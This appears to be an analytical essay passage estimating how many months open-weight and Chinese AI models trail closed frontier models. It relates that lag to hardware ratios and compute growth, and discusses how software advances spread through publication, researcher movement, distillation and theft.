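Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time from when a closed model first reached a given score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to the release of each open-weight model with the same score. Epoch AI uses its own Capabilities Index, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight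 whose questions are secret.

| Measure | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, November 2026 | Raschka | 64 days |
| Average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Cybersecurity | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

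The longer lag estimates are probably more accurate for work that matters, because developers can tune a model to do well on a public benchmark, and its training data may include the questions. All these comparisons also leave out models that American developers have built but not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Even a lag of ten months is short for such a large difference in hardware. At the 3.3-fold annual growth rate of world computing capacity, a ninefold gap is equivalent to 22 months of growth. But a rival's software also improves while its hardware grows. If it always has software as good as the leader's, the time it takes to reach the leader's present level is:

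**Lag in years = ln(hardware ratio) ÷ ln(annual growth in effective compute)**

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a ninefold hardware gap means a lag of about 11 months, and a sevenfold gap means about 10. The measured lags are shorter, so the best Chinese developers seem to do better than the national totals would predict, even assuming their software is as good as the leader's.

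One likely reason is that a developer with few chips can concentrate them on a single model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect individual training runs less easily than a whole ecosystem. A country short of chips may still train one excellent model but have too few left to serve many customers or try many ideas at once. The national ratio also doesn't measure the gap between two particular developers, because the American total includes the chips of many companies that don't train frontier models. Chinese developers have also been able to rent chips abroad and learn from American models.

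Plentiful hardware doesn't guarantee a good model. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, but its open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind the best closed models when it came out in December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was less than half as far behind at release. Amazon rents much of its hardware to Anthropic and other customers, however, so Ergo doesn't show what Amazon could do if it used all of that hardware itself.

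A developer's lag grows between its releases as other developers move ahead. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 in less than a month. If Moonshot releases a major model every six months and each starts two months behind, its newest model is about five months behind on average. With a year between releases and the same starting lag, the average would be eight months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar figure of up to nine months for Chinese models under the new restrictions.

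### How software advances reach rivals

A software lead lasts until rivals learn the method, find another that works as well, or obtain the resulting model. Methods spread most easily through publication. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that China's frontier laboratories, with some exceptions, have openly published details of their models. American developers also benefit from these publications, and they can apply a Chinese method to far more chips than its inventors have. An American developer that found a decisive method would have little reason to publish it.

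Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable, so staff at OpenAI or Anthropic can usually join a competitor, although trade-secret law limits what they can bring. Movement between countries seems to favor the leader. Wang reports that American laboratories attract many Chinese researchers with higher salaries, talented colleagues and access to more computing power. If AI systems take over most of the research, fewer people may understand a new method well enough to explain it to another company.

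Imitation can be faster because the imitator doesn't need to know how the original model works if it can collect enough of the model's answers for distillation. Anthropic names distillation and access to American computing power as two of the ways Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier. Anthropic has reason to emphasize the problem, since it sells the models that its rivals would be copying and wants the government to stop the copying. But distillation does work, and it would help explain why the measured lags are so short.

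Distillation requires access to the leader's model, and a developer might not sell access to its best model during a software-driven intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use the relevant systems internally, and that AI could take over much of their research without outsiders being able to see it. Rivals would then have nothing to imitate and might not know they were behind. A lead that the developer is trying to hide may therefore be much longer than today's lag of a few months.

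Theft could get around this secrecy. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a 2025 scenario in which China steals American software secrets and finished models but remains three to six months behind through 2028 because it has less computing power. The scenario is speculative, but a shortage of computing power would limit a rival even after a theft. A rival that stole the leader's model and had a ninth as many similar chips could run only about a ninth as many copies.

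The shortage would matter more as AI did more of the research. Parrack argues that additional chips would then provide both more AI researchers and more experiments. A rival with a ninth of the leader's hardware could be only months behind today but fall much further behind once AI research was fully automated.

How far ahead a given delay puts the leader also depends on how fast the leader is progressing. If rivals need four months to copy a new method and the leader's AI is improving at ten times today's pace, the leader will make more progress in that time than it would in three years at today's pace. If the rivals have equally good AI researchers that can copy the method ten times as fast, the delay shrinks to 12 days.

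Chan and colleagues say that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power. That seems most likely among developers with similar hardware and AI systems that can already do much of the research. A rival without such systems would still need months to copy the method. Over four months, the rival's computing power would increase by only about 60% even if it were growing fourfold a year, so more chips would do little to make up for the missing software.
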